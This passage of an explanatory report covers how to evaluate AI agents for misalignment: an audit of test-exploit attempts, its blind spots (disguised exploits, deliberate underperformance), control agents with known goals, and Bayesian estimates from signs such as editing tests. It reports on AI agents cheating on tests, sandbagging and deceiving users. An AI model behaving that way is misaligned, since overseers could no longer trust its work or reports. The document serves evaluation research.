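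The audit found attempts to cheat in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Even if the forecast had been too high by the full 100 points in each of these runs, they would have added less than 2 points to the average overestimate of 21. The models that tried to cheat most often were not always the most overconfident. Gemini 4 Argon had the highest rate of attempts, 5.3%, and the largest overestimate, but Beam 1.0 had the third-highest rate, 4.3%, and the smallest overestimate.

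The true number of exploits could be higher. Cole and colleagues left out eleven borderline cases, which would raise the rate to 1.7% if included, and recorded false claims of success separately. Because the audit required an agent's commands to show the purpose of an exploit, it might have missed exploits disguised as ordinary engineering. It might also have missed exploits that neither the language models nor the researchers recognized. An audit for exploits also can't detect an agent that deliberately does poor work, because there is no exploit to find.

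The audit found no exploit attempts in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 208 runs. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 1.4% if the audit catches every attempt, or 2.9% if it catches only half. The audit therefore rules out detectable exploits as the main cause of the overestimates, but it cannot show that a particular agent is aligned.

### Agents with known goals

To check whether an evaluation distinguishes misaligned agents from honest ones, the evaluator can run it on agents whose goals are known in advance. These could include an agent trained to exploit the tests, an honest agent of the same ability, and an honest but weaker one. If the evaluation flags all three, it is probably detecting difficult tasks rather than misalignment, and if it flags none, it is missing at least one kind of misalignment.

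In their study of emergent misalignment, Domingues and colleagues trained a control model for 12 of their 13 harmful training sets, using the same prompts with harmless answers and the same settings and random seed. The control models showed almost no increase in misbehavior, so neither the extra training nor the provocative test questions can explain the increase in the models trained on harmful answers. They also removed test questions on the same subject as the training data. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code was not asked about malware, because misbehavior there would only repeat what it had learned.

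In one study, models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehavior differed widely in what they did wrong. Some kinds of misbehavior, such as deception, may be much harder to detect than others. Catching an agent that exploits tests is therefore little evidence that the evaluation would catch an agent that deceives its users.

The main risk is that agents deliberately trained to have a hidden goal are too easy to detect. Their developers know the goal and can design the evaluation around it, while a goal that arises by accident may affect behavior in ways nobody expects. The CoinRun agent that ran to the end of the level is a useful addition because its wrong goal came from ordinary training.

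### From signs to a probability

Agents with known goals also provide the numbers needed to estimate how likely an agent is to be misaligned. Suppose that 2% of agents are misaligned, and that 90% of these cause a surprise, compared with 30% of the rest. A second sign, such as trying to edit the tests, appears in 80% of misaligned agents and 5% of the others. Assume for now that the signs are independent within each group, so an agent that causes a surprise is no more likely than others in its group to show the second sign. Out of 10,000 agents, the numbers would be as follows.

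| | Misaligned | Not misaligned | Share misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| With a surprise | 180 | 2,940 | 6% |
| With a surprise and the second sign | 144 | 147 | 49% |

The surprise is three times as common among misaligned agents as among aligned ones, but misaligned agents are so rare that most surprises still come from aligned agents. The second sign is 16 times as common among misaligned agents, so it changes the estimate much more. The odds of misalignment start at 1 to 49, become 3 to 49 after the surprise, and become 48 to 49 after the second sign.

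Multiplying the odds in this way can be badly wrong if the signs are not independent. Unclear instructions might make an honest agent both fail unexpectedly and edit a test that it believes is broken. In the example, 5% of the honest agents, or 490, show the second sign. If all 490 also cause a surprise, the last row has 144 misaligned agents and 490 honest ones, and the probability is 23% instead of 49%. In the extreme case, the second sign only repeats the first, as when two supervisors built on the same model make the same mistake about a transcript. Together they provide one piece of evidence, and the probability stays at 6%.

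Dependence can also strengthen the evidence. If only 20 honest agents showed both signs, the probability would be 88%. This could happen if honest agents usually cause surprises by finding a better method, which leaves them no reason to touch the tests.

Three surprises from the same agent would raise the probability of misalignment to 36% if they were independent, but repeated surprises often aren't. If the supervisor overrates a certain kind of task, every attempt at one will produce a surprise, whatever the agent's goal. Repeating a run can rule out chance, but it adds little evidence of misalignment unless the evaluator also changes the task or the supervisor.

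The rates are uncertain. If one of 20 honest agents shows the second sign, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 25%. At 25%, the final probability would be 16% instead of 49%.

The share of misaligned agents is even harder to estimate. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* notes that researchers usually find concerning behavior by deliberately searching for it, so it is unclear how common such behavior is in ordinary use. The table shows how much the starting share matters when the signs are independent and the rest of the example stays the same.

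| Misaligned agents at the start | After a surprise | After both signs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 9% |
| 2% | 6% | 49% |
| 10% | 25% | 84% |

An evaluator also has to avoid counting the surprise twice. If the 2% came from agents that someone investigated because they caused a surprise, the 2% already accounts for that evidence. The second sign would then raise the probability from 2% to 25%, not to 49%.
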